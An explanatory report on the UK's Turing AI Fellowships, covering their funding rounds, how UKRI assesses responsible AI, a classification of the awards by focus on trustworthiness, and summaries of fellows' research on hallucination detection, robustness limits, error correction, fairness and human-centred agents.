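# Trustworthy, safe and responsible AI in the UK's Turing AI Fellowships

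## How the fellowships work and how the awards divide

The Turing AI Fellowships are UK government awards to individual researchers in artificial intelligence. Each one pays for a researcher and a team at a British university for several years. The government funded thirty fellows between 2019 and 2024 and announced twenty more on 16 November 2026. The money comes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. One of its councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), has run the scheme since 2020.

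The fellowships originated in a government-commissioned review of the AI sector, which recommended an international fellowship programme. The AI Sector Deal, a package of industrial policy, followed in early 2018. In that year's budget, ministers committed up to £50 million to fellowships that would "bring the best global researchers in AI to the UK", according to UKRI's *Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships*, the call for applications to the 2024 round. The figure later settled at £46 million, the sum given in *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, the government's page on the scheme, last updated in February 2025. The stated purpose was to retain, attract and develop researchers, and ministers did not set the scheme up as a safety programme.

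Turing AI Fellowships are easily confused with the "Turing Fellows" appointed by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. "Turing Fellow" is an affiliation for established academics and has nothing to do with these grants. Reuben College, part of the University of Oxford, reported a single batch of 400 Turing Fellows from 13 partner universities. Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary researchers shine at the Alan Turing Institute* distinguishes three new Turing Fellows from Maria Liakata, who holds a Turing AI Fellowship. But the headline of the University of Nottingham's *World-leading researcher named as Turing fellow* (2024) refers to Steve Benford, who holds one of the government's awards. The Institute did, however, run the scheme's 2019 pilot, and it has since organised events for the Turing AI Fellows as a group.

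### Rounds and money

| Year | Scheme | Awards | Announced money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Turing AI Fellowships (pilot) | 5 | No separate sum |
| 2020 | Acceleration Fellowships | 15 | £20m, plus £2.3m |
| 2021 | World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, round one | 5 | £18m |
| 2023 | World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, round two | 2 | £8m |
| 2024 | World-Leading Researcher Fellowships, round three | 3 | £15m |
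| 2026 | Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships | 17 | Over £39m, shared with the Global Fellowships |
| 2026 | Global Fellowships | 3 | (see above) |

The Acceleration Fellowships went to mid-career researchers whom UKRI judged likely to become leaders in the field. The extra £2.3 million came from a separate fund for mathematical sciences. When UKRI announced the round in November 2020, it explained that this was because some applications were largely mathematics. The World-Leading Researcher Fellowships were much larger and went to people already at the top of the field. Future Care Capital, a health and care charity, put the total for the first five at £18 million. In October 2021 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, promised up to £20 million more to double their number, and UKRI split that money between two further rounds.

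The government's account of the scheme does not give the value of the five pilot awards made in 2019. Research Live's *Five Turing AI fellowships named* counts the 2021 awards as part of the £46 million, and UKRI had said the same of the 2020 awards. Subtracting the £20 million and £18 million for those two rounds leaves about £8 million for the pilot awards, which would also have to cover any running costs. This estimate deserves little weight because it relies on rounded figures from press releases.

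The 2024 round was also larger than planned. UKRI had budgeted £12 million for it, in awards of £3 million to £5 million, but announced £15 million for three people. The University of Nottingham gave the value of Benford's award as £6 million, above the £5 million ceiling. UKRI pays 80% of a project's cost, so the university may have been quoting the full cost.

The announced sums total a little over £102 million, not counting anything for 2019. The 2026 cohort accounts for well over a third of that, and its two schemes differ considerably from the earlier fellowships. UKRI created the Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships for established researchers in other disciplines who want to bring AI into their own work. They last three years, and UKRI pays up to £1.75 million for each. The Global Fellowships are for AI researchers who have been living outside the UK for at least two years. They last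 five years and are worth up to £4.5 million each. UKRI had planned for up to twelve Pioneer Fellows and up to five Global Fellows, but it appointed seventeen Pioneer Fellows and three Global Fellows.

### What UKRI asks of every fellow

UKRI has asked for responsible AI in some form in every round it has run. Two terms in its documents sound closer to AI safety than they are. "Responsible research and innovation" means thinking through a project's ethical and social consequences and managing them. It covers matters like consent for the use of patient data. "Trusted research" is about security in international collaboration: export controls, due diligence on foreign partners, and military uses of civilian work. A fellow could meet both requirements without studying whether an AI system is trustworthy.

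The strongest wording is in the call for the Global Fellowships, UKRI's *Turing AI Global Fellowships*. UKRI wrote that all proposed work "must embed trustworthy, socially responsible and sustainable AI approaches". None of the scheme's four objectives in the same document includes trustworthiness. They are to bring talented people to Britain for core AI research, have them influence the direction of British AI, develop their careers and those of their teams, and encourage collaboration.

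The assessors score trustworthiness to some degree. In the "Approach" part of the proposal, applicants had to explain how they would embed trustworthy, sustainable and socially responsible AI. This was one of five additional points, alongside others such as a project timeline and a data plan. Ethics and responsible innovation was also a separate assessment area, one of eight, with a 500-word answer in which applicants had to consider misuse of the research and accidental harm, among other things. Applicants who saw no ethical issues could say so and explain why. UKRI published no weights for the eight areas, saying only that the first panel would focus more on the research and the interview more on the person.

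So the assessors treat trustworthiness as a matter of how the research is conducted. An applicant who proposed to study the trustworthiness of AI had no stated advantage over one who proposed a better model of proteins, if both had a sensible plan for doing the work responsibly. Fellows must report on outputs, outcomes, impacts and spending, but UKRI did not list any measure of whether the resulting systems are trustworthy.

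For the Pioneers, UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)* uses the softer term "responsible AI". Ethics and responsible innovation was again one of eight assessment areas, and applicants had to mention responsible AI a second time under "Advocacy and leadership", in a list that also included career development and monitoring progress. The eligibility rules probably matter more. UKRI barred anyone with a background in core AI research and wanted each proposal to address a problem in the applicant's own discipline. The fields it particularly welcomed were engineering biology, frontier physics, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Most people who work on the robustness or safety of AI were therefore ineligible for seventeen of the twenty awards.

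The earlier calls tied responsibility more closely to the quality of the research. In the 2024 World-Leading round, plans for responsible innovation were part of the primary criterion, the quality and novelty of the fellowship's vision. They were also part of a secondary criterion on national importance, with a focus on ethics, inclusion and public engagement. UKRI also told applicants to consider bias, privacy and security "where appropriate". The government's page on the 2020 Acceleration Fellows includes "safe, ethical and responsible AI technologies" at all stages of research in one of its aims. It is the only one of these texts that describes the technology as "safe". Without weights or panel scores, nobody outside UKRI can tell whether any of this decided an award.

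UKRI could also have favoured trustworthy AI when it decided which applications to fund. In both 2026 schemes, it reserved the right to consider the balance of its portfolio and the government's strategic priorities as well as the panels' recommendations. For the Pioneers, it said it might fund a lower-ranked application on those grounds. The priorities it cited were the Industrial Strategy and the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for growth through AI.

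### Sorting the first thirty awards

Every fellow had to promise responsible conduct, so the awards are sorted below by the published aim of the research instead. The sorting uses each project's title and the "research area" column in *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, along with UKRI's announcement text for the 2020 and 2024 rounds. Placements for the 2019, 2021 and 2023 rounds are less certain because they rely on title and research area alone.

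A *trust property* is a feature of an AI system that gives people reason to rely on it. Robustness means that a system still behaves correctly when its inputs are unusual, noisy or deliberately altered. Explainability, also called interpretability, is the degree to which people can learn why a system gave a particular output. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats groups or individuals, measured by a stated criterion. Calibrated uncertainty means that a system's confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Human-centred AI, a looser term, is AI designed around the needs, judgement and participation of the people it affects.

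A *trust-centred* award is one whose published aim is a trust property of AI, or the relation between AI and the people who use it. A *mixed* award has another main aim, but its published description also includes a trust property. A *capability or application* award is for a new AI ability, theory, hardware, or a use in science or industry, with no trust property prominent in the aim. None of the three labels is based on whether an award addresses risks from advanced AI, meaning large-scale harm from very capable systems through loss of human control, misaligned goals or catastrophic misuse, so a trust-centred award may not address them.

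| Round | Trust-centred | Mixed | Capability or application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gal | Dodwell, Lawrence, Scaife | Liakata |
| 2020 | Santos-Rodriguez, Stein, Tyukin, Weller | Faisal, Nemeth, Yau | Coyle, Dalton, Damoulas, He, Hernández-Lobato, Hurtado, Lehre, Montana |
| 2021 | Ghahramani, Kaski, Torr | Wooldridge | Lapata |
| 2023 | Noble | – | Bronstein |
| 2024 | Benford, Ramamoorthy | – | Zafeiriou |
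| **Total** | **11** | **7** | **12** |

Some fellowships are easy to classify. Adrian Weller's belongs under trustworthy AI, since his project is called "Trustworthy Machine Learning" and its listed research areas begin with fairness, explainability and robustness. Two that fall outside it are those of Antonio Hurtado, who builds computing hardware that runs on light, and Per Kristian Lehre, who works out how long a family of optimisation algorithms takes to run.

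The seven mixed awards are harder to classify. Aldo Faisal's main aim is to recommend treatments for hospital patients, but UKRI added that the system would give its reasons in a form that clinicians find meaningful. Christopher Nemeth promised "transparent and interpretable" tools for decisions, and Christopher Yau promised more interpretable predictions of how cancers develop. The research areas of Anna Scaife, an astrophysicist, include uncertainty calibration, and those of Timothy Dodwell, who works on testing in manufacturing, include uncertainty quantification. Michael Wooldridge's work on simulating large populations of agents includes verifying, validating and calibrating the models. Neil Lawrence's award has the weakest link to trust. He works on designing machine learning systems for deployment, and the nearest thing to a trust property in his entry is "data governance".

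Two of the trust-centred awards could reasonably be classified differently. One is Benford's. He works with artists on robots that dance, play music with people or embrace them. According to UKRI's announcement of the 2024 round, *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*, he aims for AI that "embraces ambiguity", which is close to the opposite of what an engineer would call reliable. He is in the trust-centred column because the relation between people and AI is the main subject of his research. Someone who thinks of trustworthiness as a technical property would leave him out.

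Zoubin Ghahramani's fellowship is hard to classify for a different reason. The case for counting it as trustworthy AI rests mostly on the word "Robust" in its title, "Advancing Modern Data-Driven Robust AI". His listed research areas are Bayesian machine learning, understanding deep learning, probabilistic programming and simulation, and any of these could just as well belong to a project on better general methods.

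If only a trust property of the AI itself counts, and human-centred design alone does not, Benford, Samuel Kaski (teams of humans and AI in research) and Subramanian Ramamoorthy (robots that individual users can teach) move to the capability or application column. The totals become 8 trust-centred, 7 mixed and 15 capability or application. If the property must also appear somewhere besides the title, Ghahramani becomes mixed and the totals are 7, 8 and 15.

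A looser rule that counted passing mentions of robustness would move the figures in the other direction. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato's generative models of molecules are meant to be robust, Theodoros Damoulas's digital twins will allow "robust simulation", and Lehre lists robust optimisation. Under that rule all three awards would be mixed, for totals of 11, 10 and 9. They stay in the capability or application column because in each case "robust" describes how well the tool should do its main job. Under the main rule, 18 of the 30 awards have some trust property or human-centred aim in their published description, compared with 15 under the stricter rule and 21 under the looser one.

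The average World-Leading award was worth nearly three times the average Acceleration award, and trust-centred work makes up 6 of the 10 World-Leading awards but only 4 of the 15 Acceleration awards. Trust-centred fellows hold 40% of the awards, but would have received nearly half the money announced from 2020 to 2024 if every award had been the average size for its round. The stricter rule excludes the three human-centred fellows, two of them from the expensive 2024 round, and brings the two shares almost level, at 28% of the awards and about 27% of the money.

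### The cohort of 2026

UKRI described the twenty fellows of November 2026 mainly by how they would use AI, in areas from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. "Safety" here refers to nuclear reactors rather than AI. Thiago Sogo Bezerra of King's College London, for example, will use AI with new detectors to measure neutrinos, particles that may help monitor nuclear plants.

Only six of the twenty fellows can be sorted with any confidence, and five of them, including Bezerra, have capability or application awards. *University Of Glasgow Researcher Awarded Prestigious UKRI AI Fellowship* (Downie, 2026) identifies Roisin Buckley's award as a Pioneer Fellowship. Buckley will build tools to predict conditions underground and beneath the seabed, chiefly for offshore energy. Neil Cummins, an economic historian, will use AI to transcribe 1.2 million handwritten wills at The National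 Archives, according to the London School of Economics (LSE). Jonathan Phillips will work on protein design, and Michael Tadao Inouye will apply AI to large-scale health data.

The sixth is Jocelyn Monroe, a particle physicist and one of two Oxford academics in the cohort (Indaco, *Professor Monroe awarded Turing AI fellowship*). UKRI described her project as using the search for dark matter "to develop more trustworthy AI systems" that can pick out extremely rare events. Mixed seems the safer label for this award. Read literally, the description makes trustworthy AI the goal and dark matter the means, which would make the award trust-centred, but that reading rests on one sentence in a press release. As a physicist, Monroe is also probably a Pioneer Fellow, in which case she had to propose a research problem in her own field.

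Of the six awards above, none centres on trust, one is mixed and five focus on capability or application. This count does not describe the whole cohort, because the other fourteen awards remain uncounted. The fourteen probably include all three Global Fellows, whose names are missing, because each of the six projects uses AI in another discipline and UKRI said it would reject Global proposals that merely applied existing methods. Their absence is a serious gap because the Global scheme was the only one in 2026 open to people who do core AI research, which makes it the most likely to include a trust-centred award. At £4.5 million each, its three fellows could also hold as much as £13.5 million, about a third of the cohort's money.

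### Which results count as a fellowship's own

The awards are sorted above by their published aims, which describe what the fellows planned to do. Deciding what they went on to do requires a rule of attribution, because most of them had other grants and collaborators, and UKRI's minimum expectation is that they spend about half their working time on the fellowship. In this report, a result counts as a fellowship's own only if the paper or project page acknowledges the award. A fellow's other work may still be relevant as background, but it is not evidence of what the scheme paid for.

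The rule is workable because UKRI's calls for both the 2024 and the Global awards require fellows to name the fellowship in publications and other materials from the work it funds. A missing acknowledgement is therefore some evidence that the fellowship did not fund the work, but it is not proof, because researchers forget. When a paper lists four funders, readers also can't tell which of them paid for the important part.

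## Fellowships on robustness, fairness and explanation

Five of the trust-centred awards, held by Yarin Gal, Zoubin Ghahramani, Philip Torr, Ivan Tyukin and Adrian Weller, are for research on AI systems themselves rather than on the people who work with them. Most of the planned work is on how to predict, prevent or catch errors, or keep them from falling mainly on one group. Less of it is on explanation. Weller named interpretability as one of three measures of trustworthiness, alongside fairness and robustness, and Tyukin included "explainable" in a list of six properties he wanted AI to have, but neither made explanation the centre of a project.

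### Models that report their uncertainty

An image classifier normally outputs only its best answer, so a doctor who gets a diagnosis from one can't tell whether the evidence for it was overwhelming or barely stronger than the evidence for the next answer. With a reliable measure of uncertainty, the doctor could check the doubtful cases, or the system could withhold its answer in those cases. Bayesian deep learning, the field in the title of Gal's 2019 project, provides this measure by treating the numbers inside a neural network as uncertain. Many different settings of those numbers fit the training data about equally well. When these settings give different predictions for a new input, the network's answer is less trustworthy.

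According to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*, Gal planned to advance the field through public challenges based on real industrial uses of AI, in which entrants would produce new safe and robust tools for companies. It is unclear how many of these challenges took place or whether companies adopted any resulting tools.

The best-known result that may have come from the award is a method Gal's group developed for detecting false answers from chatbots. The University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the Alan Turing Institute as a part funder of the work. The money probably came through the fellowship, because the Institute ran the 2019 pilot and Gal's five-year award would have been near its end when the study came out, but the university did not name the fellowship.

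Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to detect "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They put the same question to a language model ten times, with some randomness in how it picks words. A second language model then compares the answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The last step is to measure how widely the answers spread over the groups:

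H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, H is about 0.90. It is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.30 if all ten differ. The main version also weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, and the two versions perform about equally well. Without grouping by meaning, differences in phrasing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", would raise the entropy even though the answer is the same.

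Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the 30 pairs of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over wordings scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687.

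The method generates ten answers, which takes several times as much computing as generating one, and it can group them wrongly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", the method put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

### Errors that repeat

A more serious limit is that the formula gives H = 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times, just as it does for one that gives the right answer ten times. This can happen when the training data contain a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from their definition of confabulation, and Farquhar said when the paper came out that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

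Later work has measured how much this matters. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of one small Llama model's false answers were identical in all ten samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that repeat from errors that vary, counting an error as repeating if the model's standard answer and fifteen random samples all had the same wrong meaning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on the errors that vary and 0.46 on the errors that repeat, slightly worse than chance.

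Some of that collapse follows from the study's design, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. Their finding about model size is more informative. In the Qwen and Llama families, up to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while errors that repeated stayed about as common or rose slightly. Farquhar and colleagues had expected confabulations to persist in more capable models. If the pattern Tan and colleagues found holds for today's much larger systems, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

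Invented claims can also be harder to detect in long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first invented claim in a run with the ones that directly followed it. In four small Qwen models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later inventions, which outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. Once a false claim is part of the text, the words that follow become predictable again, so semantic entropy falls even though the errors continue.

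*BEACON* (2026) reports a score of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own, against 0.825 for a detector that combines it with thirty other signals. The combined detector's developers ran this comparison on their own benchmark, so it deserves less weight than the results of Tan and colleagues. Tan and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which relies on the fact that different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Adding evidence from a second model to a detector trained on the first one's internal state raised its score on the Llama model's repeating errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

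Ghahramani's 2021 award overlaps with this subject. The University of Oxford's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows* puts UKRI's support for it at £2.6 million, with another £1.45 million from partners including Wayve, a self-driving company. Ghahramani wanted AI systems to report when they cannot find a correct conclusion, instead of reaching an incorrect one. That aim connects the project to trust more strongly than the word "Robust" in its title does. He also planned systems that adapt to new data, and tools to automate building and maintaining machine learning systems.

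He was to hold the fellowship while remaining a senior director at Google. It is unclear whether that arrangement ran as planned or which results the fellowship funded. Without a paper that credits the award, there is little beyond its aims to judge it by.

### Deliberately altered inputs

Torr's £3 million award deals with deliberately caused errors. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail. In the usual formal version, an attacker looks for a change ζ to an input x, smaller than some limit, that makes the model's output on x + ζ differ from its output on x. A change to an image can be too slight for a person to notice. The university's announcement gives a physical example, in which markers on the ground could fool the networks behind a car's autopilot and make the car swerve into the opposite lane.

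The same idea is harder to apply to language models. An image's pixels can change by tiny amounts, but words can't, and replacing one word may reverse a sentence's meaning. Fair testing therefore requires checking that the altered text still has the same correct answer.

Torr planned to use the money to create a centre of excellence for deep learning that is "reliable, robust and deployable", according to the University of Oxford's *Two Oxford University professors appointed first Turing Artificial Intelligence Research Fellows*. At least two later papers on generative AI acknowledge the fellowship: *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) and *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). Neither is mainly about adversarial examples. The 2026 paper's main finding, given in its title, concerns robustness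 only in the loose sense that a good score on one kind of task is a poor guide to performance on a neighbouring one. That paper also had many other funders, so it is uncertain how much the fellowship contributed.

*Deep deterministic uncertainty*, presented at a major computer vision conference in 2023, includes both Torr and Gal among its authors. It is unclear whether either fellowship funded it. The centre's work on adversarial attacks was the core of the original plan, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

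### Certificates and what they can't guarantee

One defence against altered inputs is certification, which means proving mathematically that no change below a stated size can alter a model's output on a particular input. Unlike ordinary testing, the proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The official abstract of Tyukin's award, UKRI's *Turing AI Fellowship*, describes the danger as "uncertified data-driven AI". Tyukin promised both certifiable systems and a formal understanding of the limits of AI built from data.

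His group's clearest result concerns those limits. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the fellowship by name in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*. They study networks that sort inputs of n numbers into two classes. They assume that inputs from different classes are always at least a fixed distance apart, so no input is inherently ambiguous.

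Even so, they prove that for a large family of data distributions there is a network that makes no errors on its M training and test examples, yet is unstable on nearly half of them, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the input can flip the answer. For any q between 0 and 1/2, at least (1/2 − q)M examples are unstable with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M). With 10,000 examples and q = 0.02, at least 4,800 are unstable with a probability above 99.9%. A random small change flips the answer on any one of these examples with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of values in each input. With only 20 values, it fails to flip the answer less than once in a million tries.

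For the same data, there is also a stable network with the same architecture that makes no errors, and the numbers inside it can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable one. Training normally rewards low error, so it doesn't favour the stable network when both have zero error. Limiting the size of a network's weights, a common precaution, doesn't solve the problem. Training on altered copies of the data might, but the number of alterations to check becomes overwhelming when n is large.

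Certificates have a related weakness. Bastounis and colleagues show that a network can be provably robust on every example in a data set and still be unstable on a future input. The probability of meeting such an input can be very small, but engineers of safety-critical systems must bound it in advance. To do that without assumptions about the data, they would need to certify the network on a data set whose size grows exponentially with n.

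The theorem shows that such distributions exist, so accuracy on test data does not guarantee robustness in general. It does not show that photographs or medical records follow these distributions, and how often real networks fail in this way remains an open question. It also does not cover networks with sigmoid units, an older type of artificial neuron.

### Correcting a model without retraining it

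If developers cannot rule out errors in advance, they can try to catch them as they occur. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) describes a small add-on called a "corrector" that accepts or rejects an existing classifier's answers. The preprint names no funder, so it is not certain that the fellowship supported it. However, error correction is one of the award's listed research areas, and Tyukin and three of his co-authors had fellowship support for the 2023 theorem.

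To build a corrector without changing the original network, the researchers run the finished classifier on a fresh set of labelled examples. For each class, they separate the right answers from the wrong ones and look for a score, computed from the network's internal features, that tends to be higher for right answers. They then choose a cut-off that most of the known errors fall below. The corrector rejects any new answer that scores below the cut-off, and the case can go to a human expert.

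The guarantee comes from a standard inequality that limits how far a random sample can differ from the population it was drawn from. It holds for any distribution of data and depends only on the cut-off and the number of known errors. In one case the cut-off caught about 92% of 288 known errors, so the theory guarantees that it will miss at most 19% of future errors of that kind.

Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery, which a network had to sort into five types. The task is hard, and the network was right on only about 370 of 887 test images, or 42%. It labelled far too many sherds as the fourth type. With the corrector, the system answered for only 157 images and was right on 108 of them, or 69%. The corrector therefore caught about nine errors in ten but also rejected roughly 260 correct answers. This may suit a museum with archaeologists on hand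 to examine the rejected sherds, but it would be less useful where someone needs an answer every time.

For two of the five types, more errors got through on the test images than the theory allows: 58% against a limit of 39%, and 73% against 46%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors the network made on those types, 12 and 15. They had also used the same images to design the score and to set the cut-off, which breaks a condition of their theorem, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. Later in 2024, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues) gave upper and lower bounds on the error of the corrected system.

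### Fairness between groups

A system can make few errors overall and still make most of them at one group's expense. Weller planned to study fairness in criminal justice and healthcare. Courts and police forces use software to predict who will reoffend. One common fairness criterion for such tools is an equal false positive rate, which means that among people who do not reoffend, the tool should wrongly label the same share of each group as high risk.

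Here is an invented example with two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

This tool is fair by one reasonable standard, because a high-risk label is right 80% of the time in both groups. It also labels 80% of the reoffenders in each group as high-risk. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get the label in group A as in group B. The tool could equalise the false positive rates at 20% by labelling twelve more people in group B who will not reoffend. The label would then be right for only 16 of the 32 people labelled in group B, or 50%, compared with 80% in group A.

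Better engineering would reduce this conflict but not remove it. Let b be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders the tool finds, and v the share of its high-risk labels that are right. The false positive rate then equals t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v. If b differs between two groups while t and v are the same, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool's high-risk labels are never wrong. Somebody has to make a non-technical choice about which kind of equality matters more.

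The figures for reoffending may mislead, because they record whom the police arrested, not everyone who broke the law. If officers watch group A more closely, some of the gap between 50 and 20 comes from policing. A 2023 paper by Miri Zilka, Weller and others examines how unequal enforcement relates to risk assessment tools. It is cited in *WCLD* (2023), which presents a data set of Wisconsin court cases. Zilka, Holli Sargeant and Weller also wrote a 2022 case study of how Britain governs the algorithms in its criminal justice system, cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025). It is unclear whether the fellowship funded either cited paper, so both count as background to the award.

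*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), by an Oxford law professor, presents empirical evidence that fairness constraints can improve decisions. It challenges the common objection that fairness rules make predictions less accurate and that the extra mistakes harm society. The example shows why people believe this, since the twelve added labels are all wrong. One possible reason constraints can still improve decisions is that the records are biased. If the data overstate one group's offending, the predictions that best match the data won't best match what people did.

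Two papers that do acknowledge Weller's fellowship have other subjects. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) is about how closely the internal representations of different minds and machines match, and *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) is about AI as a partner in human thinking. Both are closer to human-centred AI than to fairness in court. It is even less clear what the award produced on healthcare, the other field Weller promised to study.

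## Human-centred fellowships, and trust within applied projects

Several methods for catching AI errors pass doubtful cases to a person as the last step. Six fellows focused mainly on that person and on the relationship between people and AI: Sebastian Stein, Samuel Kaski, Raul Santos-Rodriguez, Alison Noble, Subramanian Ramamoorthy and Steve Benford.

### Agents that learn what people want

Stein received £1.4 million over five years, according to the University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI* (2020). He wanted people to take part in AI systems' decisions instead of only supplying data. His research group, Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS), plans to give each citizen a software agent that stores personal data locally and passes on only what others need. The group also studies incentives that reward helpful behaviour and discourage exploitation. It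 is also looking at ways for citizens to get explanations and check whether a system's decisions are fair over time.

The group's work on electric cars shows how such an agent can learn. Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu (2024), in *Personalised electric vehicle charging stop planning through online estimators*, which acknowledges the fellowship, began with a survey of 1,278 drivers. Over a third were unhappy with charging on long journeys, and they disagreed about what makes a good stop. The agent assumes that a driver values a route by a weighted sum:

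u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the route, such as its charging cost, and each w is a number between −1 and 1 for how much the driver cares about that feature. The agent starts with 100 random guesses at all the weights. The driver chooses from a few routes, one that fits the agent's current estimate and others picked at random. The agent then credits each guess for every past choice that the guess would have predicted, and discards guesses that keep failing. It makes most of the replacements by recombining weights from successful guesses. Its estimate of the driver's preferences is the average of all the guesses, weighted by their credit.

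Shafipour and colleagues tested the agent on simulated journeys, using the preferences of 1,000 survey respondents. From the second choice onwards, the agent estimated the weights more accurately than three standard methods did. Its estimates kept improving, while those of the other methods showed no sign of converging.

The simulated drivers in this test always picked the route with the highest u, so the result shows only that the agent can learn the weights of someone who chooses exactly as the formula assumes. The weights are also partly an assumption, because respondents had only ranked their priorities, and the researchers gave a feature ranked second a weight of 1/2, a feature ranked fifth 1/5, and so on. The survey listed 17 features, including a safe location and provision for drivers with accessibility needs, but the test used only cost, speed, food and toilets. A driver who uses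 a wheelchair may be unable to use some stations, and a weighted sum that lets a low price make up for that could recommend one of them.

Preferences can also change with the situation. In *Public EV Charging Choices* (2025), Du, Jin and colleagues asked 50 car users to choose between a fast, expensive charging station and a slower, cheaper one. The share choosing the slower station rose from 38% to 66% when it carried a renewable-energy label. Stein's agent could treat the label as one more feature. The ten drivers whom Du and colleagues interviewed would be harder to model, because their choices depended on urgency, traffic and how well they knew the area. The same driver may therefore weight features differently on different days, which Shafipour and colleagues plan to study next. Shafipour and Stein have also co-founded a company around an app based on the research (CCAIS, *EVtonomy*,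 2023), whose users could provide evidence that simulated drivers cannot.

An agent that learns someone's preferences gives that person a say only in choices its designers have framed. Stein's group has also asked the public what AI agents should be for. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops, with eight and six members of the public, including priests, students and retirees. Participants finished stories about AI agents and built models of agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. At a third workshop, 43 people, including officials, AI experts and charity staff, judged whether some of the 14 resulting designs were feasible and when they might arrive.

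Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge that each workshop had new participants, so the people who made the designs were absent when the experts discussed them. The researchers also had to explain AI to the public before asking for opinions, which may have influenced those opinions. The workshops gathered ideas, but turning a Play-Doh model into working software is left for later work.

### Advice that the user can refuse

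Kaski's fellowship is for AI that works with people on research and design. He works on the problem that people often can't state their goals precisely. An architect can recognise a good plan for a house, for example, but could not write down a formula for one. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) presents an assistant that infers the goal as the work proceeds. The paper acknowledges the fellowship along with several Finnish funders.

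The assistant suggests an action at each step, and the user decides what to do. De Peuter and Kaski assume that users first settle on an action of their own, a, and then switch to the suggested action, a′, with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(a′) − Q(a))))

Here Q is the value the user believes an action has, and β is how reliably the user picks the better of two options. If β times the difference in value is 2, the user accepts the advice about 88% of the time; if it is −2, the user accepts it about 12% of the time.

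A refusal is therefore informative but ambiguous, because the assistant may have misjudged the user's goal, or the user may have a bias that hides the merit of the advice. The assistant keeps a probability for each combination of goal and bias, and updates these probabilities after each user action. To choose its next suggestion, it simulates how different kinds of user would respond. It favours advice that is likely to help, and also advice whose acceptance or refusal would reveal what kind of user it is advising.

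In one experiment, simulated users managed stocks of three products over 50 rounds. Like a baker, they lost future custom if they sold out and paid for storage if they made too much. Some were too optimistic about demand and others too pessimistic. The scores are averages over 20 runs:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| User alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant watches the user, then takes over | 165.6 |
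| User and assistant both act, with advice | 175.0 |
| User decides, with advice | 185.5 |
| Assistant takes over, already knowing the goal | 187.6 |

Advice alone did almost as well as an assistant with perfect knowledge of the goal. De Peuter and Kaski ran a second test, on planning a day trip, and attributed the advantage of advice there to the user's ability to refuse it, which usually stops bad advice from having an effect, as a bad automatic action would.

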